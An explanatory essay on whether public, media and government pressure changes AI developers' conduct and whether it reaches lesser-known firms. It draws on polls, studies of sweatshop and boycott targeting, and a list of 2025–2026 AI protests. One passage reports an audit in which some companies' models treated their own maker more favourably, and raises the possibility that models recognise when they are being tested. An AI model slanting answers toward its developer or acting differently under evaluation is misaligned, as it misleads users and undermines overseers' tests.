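# Does international pressure change AI developers, and does it reach only the famous ones?

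## What is pressure on an AI developer, and which developers does the public know?

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. The usual examples are OpenAI (which makes the chatbot ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude), and several other companies in the United States, China and Europe belong to the group or come close. These companies largely decide for themselves how to test a model, what to publish about its dangers and when to release it. Pressure means outsiders' attempts to change those decisions. People disagree about whether it works and whether it reaches little-known companies.

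Diplomatic pressure means demands, requests or threats from governments, including a company's own, and from international bodies. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports that in late February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic a deadline to grant the military broader access to Claude or risk losing a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to drop its conditions ruling out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

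Media pressure comes from reporting that exposes something a company would rather not discuss. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, drew headlines in 2025 for praising Adolf Hitler and producing antisemitic tropes, as the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025) notes.

Civil-society pressure covers campaigns, protests, boycotts, open letters, audits and rankings by groups outside government and business. A quiet example is an audit by two academics (Finke and Casper, 2026). *Corporate Loyalty* tested how 21 models from seven companies discussed 206 unflattering news stories, and found that four of the companies had models that went easier on their own maker. It urged developers to write impartiality into their published rules.

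All three cases have a target, which is a company that critics publicly blame for a problem and ask to change. In naming and shaming, critics publish the company's failing and rely on the damage to its reputation to make it change.

Governments have also met the companies at AI summits in Bletchley Park, Britain (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how a developer will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The number of companies later rose to 20.

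### What visibility is and what it is not

Visibility is how widely the public knows a company and how much the news covers it. More visible companies also tend to be larger, have more capable models, depend more on consumers and have better reputations, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one of these traits for an effect of visibility.

Size is the easiest trait to separate from fame. In March 2026, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026, *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*) showed 2,187 registered US voters a list of ten technology companies and asked which they had heard of. They added an invented company, Moros, to catch careless answers, and only 1.8% said they had heard of it. At least 92% had heard of each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, and 74% had heard of OpenAI. Only 54% had heard of Nvidia, which makes chips for AI and is one of the most valuable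 companies in the world.

Capability matches public familiarity even less closely. Anthropic's models are among the most capable, yet when Ipsos (2026) surveyed Americans in March 2026, only 3% had used Claude in the past week, compared with 11% for Microsoft's Copilot and 8% for Meta AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta, a company everybody knows, trained its Muse Spark model partly using Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, a Chinese company that Western consumers hardly know. Programmers also choose differently from the public. Finke and Casper drew up their first list of companies from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many developers' models. They included every company that had ranked in its weekly top nine during the preceding year, among them Moonshot and Z.ai, two Chinese developers with almost no coverage in the American press.

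A company can also be famous without having many consumers to lose. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 67% of US adults had heard of Meta AI, but only 11% of those who knew of any AI tool had used it in the past month. The figures for Gemini were 83% and 46%. Usage is an imperfect measure of how much a company depends on consumers, because many people use these products for free, Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, and Anthropic sells mainly to businesses.

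Reputation needs the most careful definition because people often confuse it with fame. The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of corporate reputations in the United States, measures fame and reputation in separate steps. According to Axios (2026), pollsters first asked 6,226 Americans to name the two companies with the best reputation and the two with the worst. The 100 companies named most often, whether as best or worst, made the list, so a widely disliked company can qualify. A second sample of 18,523 people then rated companies they were familiar with. Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th. According to Sherwood News (2026), Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet earned "very good" scores, while respondents felt less warmly about Meta and X Corp., which are just as famous.

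Anthropic's high place may partly reflect who rated it. Harris collected ratings only from people who already knew the company, and they may be unusual. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) found that half of US adults were unfamiliar with Anthropic's chief executive. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a consultancy's press release, reported a poll of registered voters at large. It put Anthropic with Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI in a group that voters viewed negatively by 20 to 42 points. Veleonis sells advice on public opinion, so its figures call for some caution.

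### How many people have heard of each developer

The widest international comparison comes from the Reuters Institute's survey, which YouGov carried out in June and July 2025 in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. On average, 73% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT, 50% of Gemini, 46% of Meta AI and 32% of Copilot. Twenty percent had heard of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot from the company of the same name, 15% of Grok, 7% of Claude and 4% of the French developer Mistral.

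Americans' awareness looks much higher a year later. Awareness of Claude was 13% in the 2025 survey and 51% in Verasight's survey of June 2026, while Grok went from 26% to 51%. Some of that rise probably comes from wording, because Verasight printed "Anthropic" beside "Claude" and "xAI / Elon Musk" beside "Grok". But Alvarez and colleagues found that 47% of voters recognised the name Anthropic alone in March 2026, so most of the increase for that company is likely to be real. Only 15% of voters recognised the name xAI, which suggests that many people know Grok and its owner without knowing which company makes it. Surveys also differ by about ten points even on the same name. For example, 42% of the voters recognised DeepSeek, compared with 31% of Verasight's adults.

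Far fewer people use these products than recognise them. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, 44% of US adults had ever used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. Among people over 65, 1% had used Claude.

News coverage gives a second measure. Finke and Casper collected *New York Times* articles and the most popular links on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, from April 2024 to April 2026, and used an AI model to assign each item to a company. OpenAI had 775 items, Google 755 and Moonshot 13. The counts are rough, and both outlets are American. The search included *Times* articles under the general tags for Google and Meta, so their totals may include stories that have little to do with AI. It used no *Times* tag for xAI or Alibaba, which probably lowers their totals.

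The tone of coverage also differed between companies that received similar amounts of it. The AI model scored each item from 0 to 10 for the harm it might do to the company's reputation. xAI and DeepSeek each had 99 items, but xAI's averaged 6.0 and DeepSeek's 2.5. Anthropic's 405 items averaged 2.9, and Meta's 419 averaged 5.0.

The table below lists Verasight's awareness figures, Ipsos's weekly use figures, and Finke and Casper's news counts. A developer counts as well known here if at least half of US adults have heard of its AI product. A dash means the source gives no figure.

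| Developer (main AI product) | US adults who have heard of the product, June 2026 | US adults who used it in the past week, March 2026 | News items, April 2024 to April 2026 | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 90% | 31% | 775 | Well known |
| Google (Gemini) | 83% | 21% | 755 | Well known |
| Meta (Meta AI) | 67% | 8% | 419 | Well known |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | 66% | 11% | – | Well known |
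| Anthropic (Claude) | 51% | 3% | 405 | Well known in the US since about 2026, less so elsewhere |
| xAI (Grok) | 51% | 5% | 99 | Well known as Grok, little known as xAI |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 31% | 1% | 99 | Borderline in the US, famous in China |
| Amazon (Nova) | – | – | – | Famous company, but pollsters seldom ask about its models |
| Mistral (Le Chat) | – | – | 28 | Lesser-known outside France |
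| Alibaba (Qwen) | – | – | 25 | Lesser-known outside China |
| ByteDance (Doubao) | – | – | – | Lesser-known outside China |
| Z.ai (GLM) | – | – | 14 | Lesser-known |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | – | – | 13 | Lesser-known |

The 50% cutoff is arbitrary, and Anthropic and xAI exceed it by only one percentage point. The grouping is also based on only one country. In France, OpinionWay's *Moteurs de recherche et outils d’IA* (2026) found that 38% of adults knew Mistral's Le Chat in February 2026, more than knew Claude (26%) or DeepSeek (23%). The Reuters Institute had found no more than 4% awareness of Mistral in any of the other five countries it surveyed.

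The contrast is starker in China, where ByteDance's Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May 2026, Qwen had 167 million and DeepSeek had 130 million, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile reported by TechNode (2026). Neither Verasight nor the Reuters Institute included Doubao in its list of products, so Western awareness of one of the world's most heavily used chatbots has not been measured. Awareness of American companies' products also varies by country. In 2025, 63% of Argentines had heard of Meta AI, compared with 22% of Japanese people.

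Awareness of a developer also varies within a country. Alvarez and colleagues found that awareness of Anthropic was 26 points higher among voters with a postgraduate degree than among those with a high-school education or less, and 20 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. Most officials, journalists and campaigners are university graduates, so they may well know a company that the public does not.

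### What a company says, publishes and does

A company's conduct has three levels: its statements, its published documents and its practice. Finke and Casper's audit covers all three on one subject. xAI makes a statement when it advertises Grok as a "truth-seeking" assistant. In the Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, OpenAI forbids the assistant to steer users toward an agenda of its own. Anthropic, in its equivalent document, asks Claude to be even-handed on political topics.

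Finke and Casper gave each company's models bad news about their own maker and about other companies, using 25 different prompts, and had AI judges score how candidly the models dealt with it. They measured favouritism on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about the model's own maker and entirely unfavourable ones about everyone else. xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. These scores are small, although a usable model could hardly come near the extremes, and each is very unlikely to be due to chance. Finke and Casper found no such favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. Yet they could find nothing that Google or Alibaba had published about conflicts of interest in their models, while xAI, which talks about truth-seeking, had the highest favouritism score of the seven companies.

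A paper response is a new statement or document with no matching change in practice. It is hard for outsiders to detect because anyone can read a policy the day it appears, but Finke and Casper needed a large experiment to check practice. Practice is also harder for some developers to reverse. DeepSeek and Alibaba release many of their systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot withdraw such a model, so criticism after its release can at best affect the next one.

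### Why a change after pressure may have another cause

If newspapers criticise a company in March and it announces a new policy in April, the criticism may have caused the change. But the company may have planned it since January, copied a rival, or prepared for a law about to take effect. Critics also tend to target a company at its worst moment, when some improvement is likely whatever they do.

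At each of the four companies whose models showed favouritism in the audit, the newest model showed the least. Finke and Casper suggest that this could reflect a trend toward less partial models, a growing ability of models to recognise that they are being tested, or coincidence. Their data cannot settle which, so they don't show whether complaints about biased chatbots had any effect.

Pressure can also make a developer better known. Average awareness of Grok in the Reuters Institute's six countries rose from 3% in 2024 to 15% in 2025, a year in which much of its publicity was bad. Comparing well-known companies with obscure ones can therefore mislead, since past criticism may have helped make some of them well known. Dates can sometimes show which came first. Anthropic entered the Axios Harris list for the first time in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), but the pollsters collected nominations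 in December 2025, two months before Hegseth's deadline, so the company's quarrel with the Pentagon probably doesn't explain its nomination.

A better test is to compare the target with similar companies that nobody criticised. If they all change at about the same time, a shared cause such as a coming law becomes more plausible. Spillover can distort this comparison, because a company that was not a target may change after watching what happened to one that was, which makes the pressure look weaker than it was. Refusals, such as Anthropic's answer to Hegseth, must also be counted, or the record will contain only successes. The hardest effect to observe is on a company that behaves well to stay out of the news, because there is no episode to study.

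## Which companies get singled out?

Campaigners aim at only a few of the companies they could blame for a problem. A developer that nobody names faces no demand, so pressure can have unequal effects before any company responds. The best evidence on how campaigners choose comes from the 1990s, when activists tried to shame American clothing brands over conditions in the factories that supplied them.

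### Who the anti-sweatshop movement named

In *Shaming the Corporation* (2014), the sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child followed 151 large US clothing, textile and footwear firms from 1993 to 2000. Earlier researchers had mostly studied famous targets, but Bartley and Child also included firms that activists left alone. They used 1,467 articles about labour disputes from two trade journals, *Bobbin* and *Women's Wear Daily*, to record attempts by outside advocacy groups to change a firm's labour practices, including protests, leafleting, pickets and human-rights lawsuits.

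Activists named 40 companies, or 26.5% of the firms, at least once in those eight years, and named 60% of those companies in more than one year. Wrongdoing does not explain well which firms they chose. Bartley says in Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are "Named and Shamed" by Activists* (2014) that critics could credibly have accused nearly all the industry's large firms of benefiting from sweatshops.

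Bartley and Child estimated how a firm's traits changed its odds of becoming a target in a given year. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) Major advertising or branding campaigns more than doubled the odds. A good reputation among executives and financial analysts, measured by *Fortune* magazine's yearly survey of admired companies, multiplied them by nearly 2.5. Firms with more assets were also more likely to be targeted, even after Bartley and Child allowed for branding and reputation. Having a charitable foundation had no statistically significant effect, and neither did appearing in the Domini 400, an index for socially responsible investors. Once activists had named a firm, they were more likely to name it again.

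The type of business mattered too. Brands that designed and marketed clothes but owned no factories had nearly 20 times general retailers' odds of being singled out, in a model that left out branding and reputation. The gap narrowed when Bartley and Child added those two factors, so part of it probably came from the brands' public image. Selling directly to shoppers did not by itself raise the odds.

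Bartley and Child also used a simple statistical test and found no extra effect of size and reputation together, beyond what each contributed alone. They then compared combinations of traits across 120 firms. Large firms with a strong brand, a good business reputation, a foundation and a place in the Domini 400 almost always became major targets. That combination scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with heavy targeting. Smaller firms with no strong brand, business reputation or foundation mostly escaped, as did a few large firms with a foundation but little branding and no special reputation.

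Activists never campaigned against Tultex, a sportswear maker that had invested little in its brand's image and had no great standing in the business world. During the 1990s it shifted from its own US factories to foreign contractors, including a crowded, badly lit plant in Aguascalientes, Mexico. Wages and hours there resembled those at a nearby factory that sewed jeans for Liz Claiborne, and both plants paid by the piece and recruited young women. Activists did criticise Liz Claiborne, but over its suppliers in Central America rather than the Mexican factory, so the comparison is loose, though it fits the statistics.

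### Why a good name can attract criticism

When a company promises to behave well, critics can hold it to that promise without first persuading the public to accept a standard of their own. Journalists also tend to find hypocrisy more interesting than ordinary wrongdoing. Phillips-Van Heusen, a shirt maker, was a useful target in a campaign over a Guatemalan factory partly because its chief executive sat on the board of Human Rights Watch. Companies without a good reputation have less to lose, and Brayden King, who studies activism against companies, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that where firms have invested little in their image, "sometimes the worst companies are ignored".

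Bartley and Child's figures support only part of this argument. Admired firms attracted more campaigns, but the *Fortune* survey measured qualities such as good management, which have little to do with virtue. Having a foundation and being listed by Domini, the two measures closest to virtue, had no clear effect on their own. A record of good works may matter mainly when a company is already large and admired.

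Bartley and Child's results may also not carry over to AI. They studied only American firms with public accounts, while several AI developers are foreign and many have been privately owned. They also expected the pattern to vary with the kind of campaign, and AI developers face both kinds they described. Where people fear for their own health, safety or dignity, they suggested, campaigners will pick companies that consumers recognise and deal with. Where the concern is for other people or distant risks, a company's wider image should matter more.

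### The targets of AI campaigns in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have built a comparable dataset for AI, so the count below is partial. It covers the main protests, open letters and boycotts between June 2025 and early December 2026 that organisers or English-language news outlets reported. Nearly all of them were in San Francisco and London. The count leaves out campaigns about other matters, such as the protests over Microsoft's business with the Israeli military.

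Google attracted most of the pressure in 2025. On 30 June PauseAI, a group that wants to halt frontier AI development, protested outside the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the promised testing report. In August PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers made a similar accusation, as Nolan reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). In September three men went on hunger strike, one outside Anthropic in San Francisco and two outside Google DeepMind, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025).

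OpenAI and Anthropic took over as the main targets in 2026. A group called QuitGPT launched a boycott of ChatGPT over political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its supporters rallied at OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March, days after the company signed a contract with the Pentagon (FOX 4, *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, 2026). In London, PauseAI (2026) and its allies led more than 300 people past three companies' offices.

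Michaël Trazzi, one of the 2025 hunger strikers, organised marches in San Francisco under the name Stop the AI Race. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reported nearly 200 people at the March event. Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) described the July march, which about 400 people joined. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported a smaller march in September. About two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI during a national walkout in October, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

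On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters and some blocked the entrance (Focal News, *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day*, 2026). Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike there four days later and was still fasting on 2 December, when Pho (2026) published *From hunger strikes to human barricades*.

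| Date | Action | Developers picketed, boycotted or accused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Protest in London | Google | PauseAI |
| August 2025 | Lawmakers' open letter | Google | Nolan |
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes in San Francisco and London | Anthropic, Google | The San Francisco Standard |
| From early 2026 | Boycott, with a rally in March | OpenAI | QuitGPT, FOX 4 |
| February 2026 | March in London | OpenAI, Google, Meta | PauseAI |
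| March 2026 | March in San Francisco | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Futurism |
| July 2026 | March in San Francisco | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Financial Express |
| September 2026 | March in San Francisco | OpenAI, Anthropic | Africanews |
| October 2026 | Rally in San Francisco, part of a national walkout | OpenAI | KQED |
| November 2026 | Blockade in San Francisco | Anthropic | Focal News |
| November to December 2026 | Hunger strike in San Francisco | Anthropic | Pho |

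OpenAI and Anthropic each appear in six of the 11 rows, Google in five, and Meta and xAI in one each. No row contains Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral or any Chinese developer, although public rankings of AI companies cover a wider group. PauseAI was already returning to the same few companies in May 2023, when it listed protests at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft within a single week.

Public recognition explains this pattern only partly. In Verasight's survey, more Americans had heard of Meta AI and Microsoft's Copilot than of Claude, yet campaigners went to Anthropic far more often. Few Americans had heard of Claude when the first hunger striker sat down outside Anthropic in September 2025. The evidence on reputation is also mixed. The idea that admired companies attract critics fits Anthropic, which did well in the Axios Harris poll, but not OpenAI, which did much worse.

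The location of a company's offices affects whether street protests target it. The London marchers walked from OpenAI's office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta, which may partly explain why Meta is in the table at all. Stop the AI Race asks every major laboratory worldwide to commit to a pause if the others do, but activists in San Francisco cannot easily march on an office in Beijing. A count based on Chinese or French sources might give different results.

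### How campaigners explain their choices

PauseAI accused Google in 2025 of breaking its commitments, in a timeline titled *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. It argued that if companies could ignore their commitments while the risks were low, nobody would be able to hold them to account later. Its immediate demands were modest: that Google define "deployment" to cover any model the public can use, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and disclose which governments and outside experts test each model.

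Some people who care about AI safety thought the lawmakers had picked the wrong company. In an online discussion of the letter, one critic objected that Meta and xAI published far less about their models' abilities than Google did. A defender replied that Google DeepMind was the only frontier developer with its headquarters in Britain, where the signatories sat in Parliament. The defender added that Meta and xAI were already known for poor safety, while Google had a better reputation and few people knew it had fallen short. This resembles the clothing industry, where a good reputation made a firm worth criticising.

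QuitGPT's organisers also say that OpenAI's conduct doesn't match its promises. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by the whistleblower-support group Psst.org, they say the campaign began when they learned that the president of OpenAI, which was founded as a nonprofit to benefit humanity, had donated millions to a political group supporting Donald Trump. They also chose OpenAI because they thought they could hurt it. QuitGPT tells supporters that OpenAI loses money, that its market share is falling, and that its users are young, progressive and often unaware of the alternatives.

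In support of the boycott, the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* compares OpenAI to the bus company in Montgomery, Alabama, which Black residents boycotted in 1955 as one weak point in a much larger system of segregation. The article calls OpenAI a perfect target because the company is so vulnerable. ChatGPT's popularity is another reason to target it, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. QuitGPT's suggested replacements include Gemini and Claude, made by two companies that other activists were picketing.

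A company that warns about AI's dangers can apparently look hypocritical both to people who fear AI and to people who don't. Anthropic's share prospectus acknowledged that letting AI systems design their successors without supervision would be unsafe, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* noted, and protesters asked why the company kept moving in that direction. Davis reports in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* that prominent supporters of faster AI development also called Anthropic disingenuous about safety.

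Well-known companies also get singled out because protests against them attract publicity. Callender told Tom's Hardware (*Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*) that a fast of 40 days or more would be "bad press for Anthropic", and he planned to move on to OpenAI afterwards. A company that reporters don't follow would face much less pressure from the same fast.

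The clearest exception is Cognition, a start-up little known outside the software industry that makes a coding agent called Devin. In 2024, The Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI companies to adopt safety policies, chose Cognition for its first major campaign. Cognition had made no safety promises, and The Midas Project complained that it had said almost nothing about safety at all. The nonprofit demanded a policy on testing for risks.

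When a reader asked why the founder's group had not targeted the developers of the underlying models, the founder largely agreed that they mattered more. But the founder wanted to win and expected that to be harder against larger companies. Cognition, the group's target, built risky systems, lagged on safety and was "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this". The founder had worked in animal advocacy, where groups first persuaded local restaurants to drop foie gras and later took on McDonald's over eggs from caged hens.

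### Do campaigners simply choose the most dangerous companies?

A simpler explanation is that campaigners target the companies they consider most dangerous. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable models, so people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control have good reason to protest against them. A protester blocking Anthropic's entrance in November told Focal News that the company was the closest to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who spoke at the protest, said Anthropic was one of the few organisations that might achieve this by 2027, according to IBTimes UK.

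For protests about catastrophic risk, a developer's technical lead seems to predict attention better than public recognition does. Meta and Microsoft are household names, but their models are less advanced and they receive little of this pressure. Most people had never heard of Anthropic in 2025, but it was already building some of the most capable models, and activists were already protesting against it.

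The harm explanation works less well if danger means careless or harmful behaviour. In its FAQ, QuitGPT agrees that Elon Musk's AI company is "way worse" than OpenAI, but adds that hardly anyone uses Grok. One reasonable reply is that a product with more users does more harm in total, even if each user faces less of it. But this doesn't explain QuitGPT's interest in OpenAI's finances, or why The Midas Project chose a small company that it thought it could beat. It also doesn't fit the lawmakers' letter, if the critics were right that other developers disclosed less.

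Campaigners therefore seem to weigh several things, including a company's capability, reach and broken promises, the chance of winning, and the distance to its nearest office. Nobody could separate these influences the way Bartley and Child did with 151 firms over eight years, because there are only 11 actions and the same few people organised many of them.

### How selection distorts comparisons

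Uneven targeting can make famous companies look more responsive than they are. Suppose every campaign has an independent 10% chance of winning a concession, whichever company it targets. A developer that faces six campaigns then has a 47% chance of making at least one concession (1 − 0.9⁶). A developer that faces one campaign has a 10% chance, and one that faces none has no chance. Someone who counted the companies that had ever conceded would conclude that fame makes developers yield, even though every company was equally likely to concede to a given campaign. Counting concessions per campaign would remove this error.

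Choosing targets for their weakness can bias comparisons between famous and obscure companies. If campaigners name an obscure company only when they expect to win, their success rate will be a poor guide to how the obscure companies they passed over would respond. They may also name a famous company they don't expect to move, because the protest will draw attention to the issue. Obscure companies would then look easier to influence than they are.

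The demands differ as well. The Midas Project asked Cognition to publish a policy. According to Davis, Callender asked Anthropic to stop training and developing AI and to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. If Cognition agrees and Anthropic refuses, that may be entirely because of what each company would have to give up.

If admired companies attract more campaigns and would have behaved better than others anyway, comparing targets with all other companies will overstate the campaigns' effect. Including companies that nobody criticised avoids this error only if their reputations were similar to the targets'. Tultex, for example, would be a poor match for Liz Claiborne because only Liz Claiborne had a good reputation in business, even though the two used similar factories.

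The rarest cases in AI are obscure developers that have faced a campaign, and they may stay rare. The Midas Project now describes its work on the donation site Every.org as "Holding The Hyperscalers Accountable", meaning the giant companies that run the largest data centres.

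## Why would a well-known company give way when a lesser-known one does not?

A famous developer may be more likely than an obscure one to give way to the same demand from campaigners. The usual argument is that it would lose more if people learned of its failings. Studies of consumer boycotts support part of this argument, but they also suggest that the most admired companies often hold out.

### A simple decision rule

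Let *p* be the chance that people who matter to a company notice its failing, *d* the loss it suffers if they do, and *c* the cost of giving critics what they want. A company that refuses loses *p* × *d* on average. A company that gives way pays *c* and, in the simplest version, avoids the loss, so it should give way when *p* × *d* is greater than *c*. The figures in these three cases are invented.

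| Company and demand | p | d | Expected loss from refusing (p × d) | c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous company, moderate demand | 0.8 | $50m | $40m | $20m | Gives way |
| Obscure company, small demand | 0.1 | $5m | $0.5m | $2m | Refuses |
| Famous company, costly demand | 0.8 | $50m | $40m | $100m | Refuses |

The obscure company refuses a request that would cost it $2 million, a tenth of what the famous one agrees to pay. If the chance of exposure rose above 40%, the obscure company would expect to lose more than $2 million by refusing and should give way. A campaign that got its name into the press might raise the chance that far. Publicity would not make the famous company accept the $100 million demand, because the company would lose only $50 million even if exposure were certain. Publicity should therefore win cheap concessions, such as a published testing policy, more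 easily than expensive ones, such as a long delay to a new model.

In *The Calculus of Compromise*, Luders (2012) used a similar comparison to explain how local civil rights campaigns in the American South won concessions. He weighed how much a target lost from protest, which corresponds to p × d, against how much it would lose by conceding. Targets resisted when they lost little from protest and would have lost a lot by conceding.

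The simple version assumes that critics stop once they get what they asked for. If a concession removes only half the expected loss, the famous company in the first case spends $20 million to save $20 million and gains nothing. A company can also offer less than its critics want. It might respond to the $100 million demand by spending $1 million on a policy document, if that calms enough people to save more than $1 million. So the rule also predicts token responses, mostly from companies under heavy pressure to do something expensive.

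### Who can make a company pay?

Public anger doesn't hurt a company until somebody acts on it. Brayden King argues in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011) that companies rely on a good image to keep employees, distributors and suppliers and to ward off regulation. Customers and investors can also hurt a company, and some of these groups know companies that the public has never heard of.

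**Consumers** are the most obvious source of loss, but often a weak one. In Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), King says that the typical boycott hardly affects sales. Shoppers are slow to change their habits, and the boycotters may never have been customers, as when animal-rights activists boycott KFC. Danye Wang, an accounting researcher, studied store visits and card payments at more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020. She found that consumers' efforts rarely succeed and that shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power, according to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* explains that in a political dispute, a company's supporters may also deliberately buy more, which is called a "buycott".

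Consumers sometimes cause large losses. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform, in the Atlantic. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by 40% at one point, according to the LSE USAPP blog (2018). Drivers could easily fill up elsewhere. Chatbot users can switch easily too, but a company loses little revenue when non-paying users leave.

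**Business customers** are fewer, and each spends more, so losing one can hurt a company. Nike resisted complaints about sweatshop labour for years, until protests broke out in the late 1990s at more than 40 universities that had contracts with it. In 1999 the company adopted a code of conduct for its factories, and over the next five years it audited them more than 600 times, according to *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015). The universities may not have been the only cause, since activists had been attacking Nike for decades.

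When a developer sells mainly to businesses, public polls are a poor guide to whether its customers would hear about a problem. Programmers were using Moonshot's models heavily while American newspapers barely mentioned the company. Moonshot could lose customers over a serious security flaw in those models even if the flaw never made the news.

Staff and recruits often learn of a failing before journalists do, and they pay attention to what their employer says in public. In Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?*, King argues that when Apple publicly opposed a ban in North Carolina, its chief executive was also telling employees what values he wanted the company to have. Few people have the skills to build frontier models, so a developer can lose expertise as well as good publicity when a researcher resigns in protest. An obscure developer may be more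 exposed to this risk if it has few senior researchers, or less exposed if its staff never expected it to be especially careful.

Investors react to news coverage, at least for a day or two. King and Soule (2007), in *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs*, studied protests against companies over 28 years. BYU News reported that share prices fell 0.4% to 1% on average, mostly on the day of the protest and the day after. The drop depended on how much space newspapers gave the story, not on the number of protesters.

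A half-percent fall in share price would take $5 billion off the value of a company worth $1 trillion, more than most of the changes campaigners ask for would cost. But the price may recover, and executives may not treat a brief fall as money lost. Pressure can also hurt a company more slowly. The Scholars Strategy Network summarises research in which companies that environmental activists had often challenged received worse environmental risk ratings, which later hurt their financial performance. A privately owned developer has no daily share price, but it still has to persuade a few large investors to fund it.

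Regulators and politicians can impose the largest losses, because they can fine a company or ban its product. They also respond to public controversy. Corporations and Health Watch's *Blacklisted Businesses* describes a study in which politicians returned a larger share of companies' campaign contributions after activists boycotted those companies. But if a regulator inspects every developer, an obscure company is as likely to be exposed as a famous one.

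### What studies of boycotts found

The best statistical evidence comes from boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, used reports in major national newspapers to examine which companies conceded. Of the 144 firms studied, 53 (37%) conceded, according to a Kellogg School of Management summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. The Scholars Strategy Network reports the share in the same study as 25%.

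Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, and that effect was stronger if their reputation had recently declined. An earlier fall in sales made no statistically significant difference. Companies with strong reputations felt safer and were more likely to "stick to their guns", in the Kellogg summary's words.

Media attention fits p in the decision rule, and a recent decline in reputation plausibly makes further damage more serious. It is harder to explain why well-regarded companies resisted, since having more reputation to lose should have made them give way more readily. A secure reputation may instead protect a company, which would make d smaller.

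King's 2011 study helps to explain why a good reputation can make a company either more or less likely to give way. It covered 133 boycotts, with enough data to analyse 177 targets. King estimated how each company's shares would have performed without the boycott, based on their relationship to the wider market over the previous 239 days. Over the day of the boycott announcement and the day after, shares fell an average of 0.46% below their expected level.

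Share prices fell more at larger companies and less at those with more spare cash. A good reputation, again measured by the *Fortune* survey, protected companies at first. After King allowed for other differences, the top group's shares did about 2.6 percentage points better than those of companies outside the ranking. Shares in some admired, cash-rich companies may even have risen.

But the top group also received 4.4 times as much further newspaper coverage as unranked companies. On each new day that newspapers reported a boycott, the share price fell by roughly another 0.6% for every earlier article about the boycott. An admired company could therefore ignore the announcement but had more reason to worry if the coverage continued.

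Companies in the middle of the *Fortune* ranking received no more coverage than unranked ones, so coverage did not rise steadily with reputation. King also counted how many articles had mentioned each company in the year before its boycott, which comes closest to measuring visibility. Companies that had been in the news more got more boycott coverage, but the link disappeared once King accounted for size, reputation and other traits. Being large and highly admired seems to have mattered more than being familiar to reporters, although these traits overlap too much for 177 cases to separate them cleanly.

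Coverage also depended on who called the boycott. Organisations with at least 4,000 members got more than ten times as much further coverage as informal groups, and a celebrity's support nearly quadrupled coverage. A small AI campaign may therefore struggle to keep a developer's failing in the news, even if the developer is famous.

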